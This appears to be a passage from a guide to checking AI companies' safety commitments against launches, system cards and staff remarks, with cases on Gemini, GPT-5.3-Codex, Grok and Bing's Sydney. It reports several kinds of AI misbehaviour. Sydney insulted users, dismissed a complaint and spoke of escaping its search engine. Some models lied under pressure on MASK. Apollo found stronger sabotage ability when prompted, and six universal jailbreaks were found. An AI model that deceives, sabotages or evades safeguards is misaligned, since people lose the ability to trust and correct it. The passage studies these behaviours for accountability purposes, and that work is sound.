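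It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed version 2 with Astra. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if a model reached Critical it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, it also described the safeguards such a model needs against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model, and judged Astra's good enough for release. It did not say in the announcement whether this description was the specification required by its 2025 commitment. If it was, OpenAI roughly kept that commitment. If OpenAI had no such specification and continued development after finding that Astra was Critical, it broke the commitment, even if a version 3 has different rules.

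A policy can also lose force while its wording stays the same. In 2023, OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the framework and doing the technical work behind it. The Next Web wrote that the company had dissolved this team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), that account came from the Financial Times, and OpenAI disputes it, saying the team remains. Comparing policy texts cannot settle this, because the dispute is about who does the work.

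## Launch announcements compared with system cards and safety policies

When a company launches a model, outsiders can check its promises against what it did on a known day. The company releases the model, describes its abilities in a post and usually publishes a system card. Investigators can compare the launch date and the company's claims about the model with the date and coverage of the safety report, which may be late, missing or about a different model. They can also compare the system card's contents with what the company's policy required, because a card published on time may still report less than the policy calls for.

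The investigator first records the date each group got access, since subscribers, developers and the general public may get it on different days. The dates of the system card and every later edit to it are also recorded. The card has to cover the version people are using, including any special mode. Many promises apply only to a company's most capable models, so it helps to note how the company described the model's performance. If it advertised the model as better than every rival, it cannot easily claim later that such a promise did not apply.

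### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The events after Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro are unusually well documented. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* gives a timeline. PauseAI was organising a protest against the company at the time, but its dates fit the reporting in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

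| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google lets anyone use the model free of charge |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Gemini's head of product tells TechCrunch that there is no model card because the release is "experimental" |
| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page model card that does not mention outside testers |
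| 28 April | Google adds a mention of "third party external testers", without naming them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | PauseAI UK publishes the parliamentarians' letter, and Google replies |

Google had advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and Nolan and Kahn concluded that the White House commitments almost certainly covered it. Google had also promised to report on its models' capabilities and limitations, first under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and again at the Seoul summit.

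The "experimental" defence is weak because the label did not restrict who could use the model. If the label were enough, a company could offer its best model to everyone for months and have to publish a report only when it dropped the word. However, the head of product used this defence only to explain why Google had not published a card. Google says it tested the model before release, and nobody has shown otherwise. The promises that Nolan and Kahn quote also set no deadline in days. Even PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of its commitment to assess risks before deployment.

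The record on outside testers is worse for Google. In April, the company did not answer when Fortune asked directly whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. In August, 60 parliamentarians by Nolan's count (the letter lists 63) accused it of "a troubling breach of trust". Google DeepMind then told Fortune that its models undergo checks during development "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told TIME that it had given the institute access only after 25 March, whereas most readers would take the statement to Fortune to mean that the institute had tested the model before release. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its other outside testers.

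Both statements may be true, but only the one to TIME shows that the institute's work came too late to influence the release. Late access does not necessarily breach the Seoul commitments, which leave the use of outside testers to the company's judgement. Google also promised in those commitments to explain how governments take part, but it did so only five months after the release, once lawmakers and journalists had pressed for an answer.

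### Deep research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, in early 2025 and published its system card weeks later, as Nolan and Kahn reported. About two months after the launch, OpenAI promised to continue publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release" and listed deep research among the releases for which it had done so. OpenAI apparently counts a card published weeks after a release as published "with" it. A critic can fairly call that a stretch, but would have trouble proving that a similar delay in future broke the promise as OpenAI meant it.

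OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. According to Nolan, the company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. This is a defensible reading of a promise about "each frontier model release", because a model weaker than others the company has tested is less likely to bring new dangers. But a model can be weaker on most benchmarks and still be better at something dangerous, and outsiders have no way to check this without a report.

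In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but does not define the term. The launch date can't settle the dispute over GPT-4.1, which is only about whether the promise covered the model.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend more computing power on a hard problem before answering. Google released the Gemini 2.5 version to subscribers on 1 August 2025 (Willison, 2025) and published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) the same day. The mode warranted separate testing because, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 2.5 Deep Think was the first Gemini model to reach the company's alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An alert threshold is a warning level set below the Critical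 Capability Level. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the Critical Capability Level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not.

On 12 February 2026, Google released a much improved version of Deep Think under the Gemini 3 name. Subscribers to its most expensive plan could use it in the Gemini app, and selected researchers, engineers and businesses could use it through the API. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and the organisation behind the benchmark verified the result. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for the new version covers reasoning, mathematics, code, physics and chemistry, but has no safety tests. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google had given the public "actual nothing" on safety at release.

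In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the policy then in force, Google DeepMind promises a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and another for a later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. This fitted what Google had published until then, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as "an optional setting" of Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that it had done "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Google's corrected position was that the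 framework did not require new tests, but that it had run some anyway and would share them soon.

On 19 February, a week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher concluded that the updated Deep Think had been running on "an entirely new model". In her view, people had apparently used an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google cited its tests of the older one.

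Google has since more or less confirmed that she was right about which model it was. Its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described 3.1 Pro as "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page now gives the February score of 84.6% under the 3.1 name. It is less clear whether the model was "entirely new". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the older card for its architecture and training data. A press officer might have shortened this to "running on Gemini 3 Pro", but that would not explain the claim that the old evaluations applied, because Google DeepMind ran new ones.

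The card for 3.1 Pro contains more about Deep Think than the dispute would suggest. Google DeepMind describes a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode" and reports results in five areas:

- On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model gave accurate and usable information but not enough detail on the critical stages to reach the Critical Capability Level.
- In cybersecurity, 3.1 Pro was stronger than Gemini 3 Pro and passed the alert threshold, as its predecessor had, but stayed below the Critical Capability Level. Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once the testers took its running costs into account.
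- On harmful manipulation, its greatest measured effect on people's beliefs was the same as Gemini 3 Pro's.
- In AI research, it averaged 1.27 on a scale adjusted to human performance, up from 1.04. It cut the running time of one training program from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94.
- On misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend, it solved three tests of awareness of its own situation almost every time. No earlier model had done so consistently. Its results on other tests were uneven, and it stayed below the alert threshold.

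Google did test Deep Think, and according to its own results the mode was not dangerous enough to need further safeguards. But the card does not give the test dates or mention the 12 February release. Google DeepMind had results in five areas ready by 19 February, so it had probably started testing before the 12th, and its second reply to the Midas Project implies that it had finished some of the work by that date. Nobody outside the company can confirm this. Users had the model for a week before Google named it or published safety results, but there is no public evidence that Google released it untested.

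The late results did not breach Google's framework either, because in it Google DeepMind promises to carry out assessments but not to publish them. The company aims to inform governments if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and it may consider sharing information with other outside organisations. The complaint about publication is stronger under the Seoul commitments, where Google promised public transparency about its testing.

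Google's claim that the framework did not require new tests is harder to defend. Mowshowitz quotes a partial defence from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who argued that a model's ability depends on how much computing power it uses to answer. Anyone could already exceed Deep Think's performance by building a system around an existing model and spending more. Brown therefore argued that developers should test what a model can do with, for example, $1,000 of computing per problem. If Google had done this for Gemini 3 Pro, releasing Deep Think would probably have made little difference to safety.

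Brown wrote this when people still believed that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Later figures undercut his argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, so 46 points of the rise from Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% to 84.6% came from the new model and only 7.5 from the mode. The usual comparison of 84.6% with 31.1% is slightly unfair to Google, because only the higher score used Deep Think. Even without it, the new model scored more than twice as high as the old one, which seems to be "a material increase in performance" on any plausible reading.

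### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published a detailed system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on launch day, 5 February 2026. It would easily pass the first comparison, but the dispute is about whether OpenAI did what its policy required.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is more cautious, stating that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. The model passed the company's bar on all three cybersecurity tests, which OpenAI regards as necessary but not sufficient for High. In one test, the model had to attack simulated networks, and it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

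The difference between Altman's post and the system card does not affect the dispute, because OpenAI wrote in the card that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lists three kinds of protection for a model at the High level in cybersecurity.

| Required by the framework | Reported in the system card | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls meeting the High standard | Access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring | Probably, though the card has little detail |
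| Safeguards against misuse, for external deployment | Training to refuse harmful requests, a two-stage monitor, action against suspicious accounts, identity checks for heavy users of risky functions | Yes, with published weaknesses |
| Safeguards against misalignment, "for large-scale internal deployment" | Monitoring of internal use, which OpenAI calls inadequate for a Safeguards Report | Disputed |

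OpenAI was open about the weaknesses in its safeguards against misuse. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many requests, and found six that worked completely. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk small enough, partly because its monitoring might catch anyone who used such a technique. A reader may disagree, but the framework leaves that judgement to the company. The passage on security refers to model weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", an earlier product, so OpenAI seems to have reused text from an older card. This is careless, but the same controls may well protect both models.

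On misalignment, the card describes a system that monitors all use of Codex inside OpenAI through the company's standard tools. The monitoring is asynchronous, so it does not check actions as they happen. OpenAI wrote that the system therefore does not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the internal document that sets out the company's protections and the evidence that they work. In a note, OpenAI added that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

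The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy and therefore California's Senate Bill 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. The company said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

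The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column describing the risk. OpenAI explains there that a model that could get around the company's controls and had long-range autonomy might undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The next column lists the safeguards, and the requirement there has no condition about autonomy. In OpenAI's favour, a safeguard is supposed to address the risk beside it, so a reader could reasonably apply the condition to the requirement too.

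The framework also has a separate table of abilities that OpenAI is still studying, including long-range autonomy. The "potential response" listed for long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. Read literally, this covers GPT-5.3-Codex. But because it appears in the entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI may have meant it only for models with that ability.

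The other passage, which is worse for OpenAI, lists arguments the company might use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough. The first is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. If a lack of autonomy removed the requirement altogether, OpenAI would have little reason to list it as a way of meeting the requirement. The more natural reading is that OpenAI should have prepared a misalignment report on GPT-5.3-Codex and argued in it that the model lacked autonomy.

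That argument would have needed evidence, and OpenAI had little. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also wrote in the card that the results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

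None of this proves that the model had long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it. The definition requires a model to carry out something like a serious cyberattack without human direction, tricking people where necessary. In tests by the security company Irregular, the model solved none of the challenges in one set of multi-stage attack scenarios. But OpenAI treated the two abilities inconsistently. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, yet it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy despite having no good test for it.

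The danger may have been small. OpenAI's internal monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave, and Apollo Research, which tested it before release, found low rates of covert deception. Apollo also found that, when told to attempt sabotage, the model was much better at it than earlier models, and warned that this may weaken safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI made such an argument when it cited the model's lack of autonomy.

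The critics have the better case on the framework's wording, and OpenAI probably breached the policy. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This is persuasive, because OpenAI announced its intended meaning in the same document in which it admitted that its monitoring fell short. Whether OpenAI broke the law is a separate question, and the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

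OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but has not yet replaced version 2. For its later Astra model, however, OpenAI says it monitors all uses of the model as an agent for misalignment, and that its security response can interrupt risky activity.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Even a numerical limit can leave room for argument about which models it covers. According to Gallagher, xAI committed in a framework published in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise states to be true. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

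If the August text limits the rule to general-purpose models, xAI complied. Otherwise the release was a breach, and explaining the rule's purpose afterwards does not change that. The explanation has some merit on safety grounds, because a test of lying in conversation may not predict how a model behaves when it edits software. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. That is a good reason to apply the limit to coding models, but it does not show whether xAI had promised to do so.

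xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, for which Gallagher gives an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". She must mean a dishonesty rate, since a model that was honest only 49% of the time could well be over the limit. Anyone who plans to accuse xAI on the strength of her figures should first compare them with the company's framework and model cards.

Grok 4.1 Thinking narrowly met the limit, with a score of 49%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move a score near 50% by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, so the same model might fail on another run. A result this close to the limit could also mean that the developer trained the model until it passed, though there is no public evidence that xAI did.

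### Frontier, deployment and material increase

This kind of evidence is especially useful because both sides can usually agree on the facts. Google did not dispute when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro or when it published the model card, and OpenAI did not deny that its framework contained the sentence about internal deployment. Anyone with saved copies can repeat the check without relying on an anonymous source or judging an engineer's reliability. Disagreements start when a promise depends on a word the company has not defined.

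"Frontier" can mean the best model in the industry, the best from one company, or anything above a fixed level. OpenAI used the second meaning to exempt GPT-4.1. The July 2023 White House commitments instead set the level at the best models then on the market. GPT-4.1 was almost certainly above that level if it stays fixed, but probably fell short if it rises as new models come out. Companies also use the word more freely in advertising than in policy. Google said the February version of Deep Think had achieved results that "push the frontier of intelligence", while maintaining that its framework required no new tests.

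The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro arose from the meaning of "deployment". In their letter, the parliamentarians asked Google to define it as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. They also asked for safety reports on a fixed timetable, the names of outside testers and the dates of their tests. These requests are sensible, and meeting them would leave critics much less to dispute. But the definition would not cover private trials or use by a company's own staff. The requirement at issue with GPT-5.3-Codex concerned "large-scale internal deployment", which may have begun well before the public launch, and OpenAI does not give a figure for "large-scale".

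"Material increase" is the vaguest of the three. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 revision, found that the new version makes it easier to understand when the company reassesses a model. In version 3.0, the relevant text for February 2026, Google DeepMind promised to look for such increases with tests that include its automated benchmarks but did not say how large an increase would count. Outsiders turn to the scores the company advertises, such as those on ARC-AGI-2. Google promised to reassess models whose performance had risen, whether or not they seemed more dangerous, but these scores can mislead as a measure of danger because a model may get much better at ARC-AGI-2's puzzles without becoming more dangerous. A company could remove much of the doubt by naming a benchmark and a number of points, but xAI's experience suggests that it would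 also have to list the models the number applies to.

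## Remarks by executives, staff and partners

When a company tests a model on the public without announcing it, there is no launch post or system card for outsiders to compare. They may learn of the test only because somebody mentions it. On 19 February 2023, less than two weeks after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, a Microsoft executive replied on Twitter to criticism of it. He wrote that the chatbot, under its code name Sydney, had been "running in several markets for a year".

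Executives, staff and partners make remarks about models in social media replies, conference talks, podcasts, sales presentations and posts on support forums. These remarks can be good evidence that people were using a model, but they are usually much weaker evidence about testing, because the speaker may not know what tests or reviews the company required, or whether anyone did them.

### Why deployments slip out

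Nobody vets a reply an executive writes on a Sunday as carefully as lawyers vet a launch post. The speaker is also thinking about things other than the safety policy. A manager under attack wants to show that the team was careful, and an engineer on a podcast may be proud of how many people use the system. Both have a reason to mention how the system is actually used, and they may not realise that this use conflicts with a promise another department wrote.

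What a speaker reveals also depends on the audience. Software developers at a conference want to know when they can get a model and who already has it, so a speaker is likely to tell them. Business partners are also worth following, because a partner that builds a product on another company's model has its own customers to impress and may not know what the developer has promised about that model.

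Sales presentations need more caution because they describe what the seller hopes customers will do. Suppose Ostrel, the hypothetical developer, shows a hospital chain a slide of its model reading scans. The slide is good evidence that Ostrel is offering the model for that purpose, but very little evidence that a hospital is using it. The offer matters if Ostrel's policy prohibits that use. To establish that a hospital is using the model, an investigator would need a contract, a customer's account or the working product.

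### Finding and saving remarks

The follow-up is often the most useful part of an exchange. Semafor quoted Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, on the year of testing. Someone on Twitter then asked him which markets he meant, and he answered, "Mostly India and Indonesia." A reader copied that answer into the comments under a newsletter post by Gary Marcus, a writer on AI. An investigator who had saved only Parakhin's first post would not have known which countries to search for users' complaints.

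It is therefore best to save the whole thread. For a talk, the slides and transcript are worth keeping as well as the recording. Automatic transcripts often garble the names of models, so quotations need to be checked against the recording. Slides may contain dates and customers' names that the speaker never reads out, though organisers sometimes post a later version than the one the audience saw. Podcasts can come out weeks after they are recorded, and "last month" then refers to the month before the recording.

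Code names are useful search terms because staff and early users may write them before the product has a public name. Searching for the code name "Sydney" alone mostly finds pages about the city, but adding "Bing" narrows the search well.

Other people's comments can save an investigator a lot of work. Another comment under Marcus's post quoted an Associated Press interview from the week of the launch, in which Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, said Sydney was an early prototype that Microsoft had tried in India and other smaller markets. Ribas had therefore disclosed the tests before Parakhin, whose posts added how long they lasted and named Indonesia. Such comments are only leads, and the investigator still has to open the original article.

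### The Sydney case

Parakhin was answering people who thought Microsoft should have anticipated the problems. The new Bing had told a New York Times columnist, Kevin Roose, that it loved him and wanted to escape from its search engine, and it had insulted other users. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) traced similar behaviour back to the previous November. Much of the rest came out more than three years later in a New Yorker investigation, which Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises.

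| Date | Disclosure | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2022 | A user in India complains on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney | Somebody outside Microsoft was using it, though few people noticed the post |
| February 2023, launch week | Ribas mentions a prototype tried in India and elsewhere | Microsoft had tested a forerunner of the new Bing abroad |
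| 19 February 2023 | Parakhin writes that Sydney ran "for a year" | The test was long and covered several markets |
| 20 February 2023 | Ben Schmidt, who works at the data company Nomic, publicises the forum complaint | A user had reported the bad behaviour before the launch |
| Later that week | Microsoft confirms that it began testing in India in late 2020, on "earlier models" | The testing had begun more than two years before the launch |
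| 14 March 2023 | Microsoft confirms that the new Bing has been using GPT-4 | The public had used GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI announced it |
| 26 October 2023 | Microsoft tells the UK government that a joint board with OpenAI reviewed GPT-4 | The companies had a review procedure and said they had used it |
| 4 June 2024 | A former OpenAI employee alleges an unapproved test in India, and Microsoft denies using any OpenAI model there | The review might have come too late |
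| 2025 | The Wall Street Journal reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval | More insiders supported the allegation |
| April 2026 | The New Yorker reports the same, and Microsoft reportedly confirms that it tested GPT-4 in India | Microsoft's denial about the model was wrong |

#### The forum complaint

In the complaint, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote that the chatbot became rude when compared to a robot called Sofia and, when Gupta threatened to report it, answered that nobody would listen. A customer service representative replied but did not seem to know what Sydney was. In an exchange dated 5 December, which Futurism found in the same thread, the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter and accused a user of spreading disinformation for saying that Elon Musk owned it.

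Marcus at first suspected a hoax, which was sensible, since anyone can post an invented conversation on a forum. Neither Mollman nor Futurism could verify the exchanges. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* checked the edit history, which showed that nobody had revised the question or the replies since posting them. If Gupta could have rewritten the post in February, its resemblance to Roose's conversation would have meant little. An unedited post from November could not have copied a conversation that had not happened yet, and few people outside the test markets would have known the name Sydney.

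Microsoft did not comment on Gupta's exchange when Fortune asked, but it confirmed testing a chatbot of that name in that country. Together these make it very likely that the complaint was genuine, though they don't establish that anyone responsible for the product at Microsoft read it.

#### Microsoft's accounts of the test

Microsoft's spokespeople told Semafor and The Verge that testing had begun in India in late 2020, with a chat feature "based on earlier models". Their statement to Digital Trends and Futurism named no country and gave the date only as "more than a year ago". Reporters who had seen only the forum thread had supposed that testing began in late 2022, so they learned something new even from the vaguer statement.

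All of this fits Parakhin's "for a year", because Microsoft could have started in India in 2020 and added other markets later. Another reader of Marcus's newsletter linked to a forum page that apparently mentioned a Bing chatbot named Sydney in 2021, which also fits.

The phrase "earlier models" was a bigger problem. It was almost certainly accurate for late 2020, before GPT-4 existed. But Microsoft could have changed the model later, and a reader would naturally take the phrase to cover the whole test, up to the launch. An investigator should have asked Microsoft which model Sydney was running on the day Gupta complained.

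Microsoft had announced the public version of the new Bing but not the model behind it, much as Google later did with Deep Think. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". GeekWire wrote that people had largely assumed this but nobody had confirmed it. OpenAI published GPT-4's system card only when it announced the model, so the first Bing users had no safety report to read. No promise to governments covered this at the time, because the White House commitments came four months later.

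#### The joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models, which Microsoft (2023) described to the UK government in a paper for that year's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability levels at which the board would review models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". They had set up the board's processes in 2021, which Microsoft pointed out was well before regulation required them to. They had since used those processes on several frontier models, "including GPT-4". Microsoft added that it runs a second safety review of its own once a model is part of a product.

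A reader who compared this paper with Parakhin's posts would have had little reason to object. Parakhin had said that Sydney ran in India, and Microsoft had said that Sydney began on earlier models. If those models were too weak to trigger a review, the board had no reason to look at them. The posts would conflict with the paper only if the test in India had used GPT-4 before the board reviewed it, and the posts mentioned neither GPT-4 nor the board.

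In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the New York Times, in a report the NZ Herald also carried, that some OpenAI employees believed the Bing version tested in India in 2022 contained GPT-4. People had told him that Microsoft did not get the board's approval before the test. By his account, the board learned of it through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

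Kokotajlo was clearly sincere. He had been prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, to remain free to criticise the company. But he was repeating what colleagues had told him, and could still have been wrong. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, flatly disagreed with him, saying that the tests in India had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023.

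The denial was a reason to trust the allegation somewhat less. If, to use invented figures, a company denies 95% of false accusations of this kind and 50% of true ones, a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. It would lower a 60% belief in the allegation to about 44%, which leaves the matter open. A denial would deserve more weight if companies seldom risked denying something that their own staff could disprove.

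Shaw's answer also seemed inconsistent with what Microsoft had told the UK government. If the joint board's processes dated from 2021, it is odd that a predecessor approved GPT-4 two years later. There may be a simple explanation, such as a change of name. Still, neither statement gives the date of the approval, and a reporter who had both could have asked for it.

Later reporting supported Kokotajlo's account. Windows Central, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that Microsoft had released a test of GPT-4 in India without proper approval from the joint board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Journal's reporter Keach Hagey, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about the India test. According to the same summary, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had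 approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but one of them, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one.

The New Yorker's reporters drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam, they found that OpenAI had advised against testing GPT-4 on Bing in India and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told them the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam adds that Microsoft confirmed the test after the investigation appeared.

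If Madhyamam reports it correctly, that confirmation settles which model Microsoft tested, but it does not address the missing approval. The evidence for that still comes from insiders, and there may be fewer independent witnesses than articles. Hilton and Kokotajlo signed the same open letter in 2024, and the Journal and the New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same people. Madhyamam also does not connect any particular document to the India test. Even so, the accounts agree on the main point, and Microsoft's original defence, that there was no OpenAI model to review, no longer holds. The test probably breached the board's procedure.

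It is harder to decide whether Microsoft misled the UK government. The statement that GPT-4 had been reviewed is true if the board or its predecessor looked at the model at any time before October 2023. But Microsoft had just described the reviews as coming before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", so a reader would conclude that GPT-4 was reviewed before either. Microsoft could reply that the limited test in India was neither a release nor a deployment, but users there were talking to the model, and some were complaining about it. The paper's summary of how Microsoft tested Bing Chat describes red teaming before the "limited release preview" and omits the Indian test.

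### What speakers do not know

Parakhin was well placed to know where Sydney was running, so his claim about that deserves much more trust than the other claim in his post, that the company had received "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He could have known that only if someone had read every complaint in every market, and Gupta's post was enough to disprove it. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

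Semafor's reporter thought executives could be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, and there is no evidence that Parakhin was lying. Senior people can report only what reaches them, so when one of them says "nobody" or "never", the investigator should ask who would have known otherwise and whether that person could have passed it on. In this case, that person was a forum representative who had apparently never heard of the product.

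The same gap weakens a defence that other Microsoft executives offered. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that problems like those in his conversation would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Mehdi told Axios that a company has to get a product out and "test it with people", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They may well be right, but public testing protects later users only if somebody reads the reports. Microsoft had already tested Sydney with people, and at least one of them had found the problem and reported it.

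Directors can be badly informed about their own company. According to Madhyamam, Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board, heard about the India test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. That morning, she could honestly have told a journalist that the public was not using GPT-4 anywhere. It is also unclear how much Altman knew. Madhyamam reports that nobody disclosed the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time, but it also reports that OpenAI advised against the test, so somebody at the company must have known of the plan.

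Spokespeople usually have no direct knowledge of the events they are asked about. Shaw was answering a question in 2024 about a test from 2022, and he probably relied on what colleagues told him. His statement about the model was wrong, but that alone doesn't show that he or anyone else meant to deceive. Investigators should ask a spokesperson where an answer came from, because "the engineers checked the logs" is a much better basis than "that is our understanding".

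A speaker's ignorance can be evidence when knowing was part of the job. If the head of Ostrel's safety review team doesn't know that customers already have a new model, the company probably released it without asking her, whereas it means little if the sales director doesn't know whether the model has passed review. Kokotajlo says the joint board, which has to approve tests in advance, learned about one from reports of strange behaviour. If he is right, that is enough to show that the review was missed.

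### What staff can say about reviews

Current and former employees of AI companies criticise them in public, sometimes in detail. Steven Adler, for example, complained that OpenAI had dropped a promise on fine-tuned models. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of a company post on its approach to safety but accused OpenAI of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had released GPT-2, a language model, in 2019. Brundage's objection is useful because he worked at OpenAI and did not object to the rest of the post, but an investigator would do better to compare the post with what OpenAI published about GPT-2 at the time.

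Both men were commenting on public documents. Disclosing a skipped review means revealing what happened inside the company, and staff have strong reasons not to. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* collects several of their explanations from June 2024. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that staff had always been free to worry about AI in public, with "just one red line", which was sharing confidential information. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and worked at METR, named confidentiality agreements as one of the biggest obstacles to criticism. She also mentioned researchers' wish to seem neutral and the informal power of the companies, which can collaborate less with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues.

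For years, OpenAI also had departing staff sign agreements not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. The agreements barred people from disclosing the agreements' existence, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. One former employee, Jeremy Schlatter, wrote that he asked for permission before saying that OpenAI had released him from his agreement. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would drop these clauses. That June, Kokotajlo and Hilton were among 13 people who signed an open letter asking companies not to punish staff for raising concerns about risk. All four signatories then working at OpenAI signed anonymously.

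This probably explains why Parakhin's remark came out in February 2023 and the allegation about the review only in 2024. He saw a year of testing in India as a point in Microsoft's favour, while the people who knew about the missing approval would have recognised it as damaging and confidential. An investigator therefore learns almost nothing from finding no public remarks about skipped reviews at a company. If staff would publicly mention a skipped review only 2% of the time, their silence barely changes the odds that one took place.

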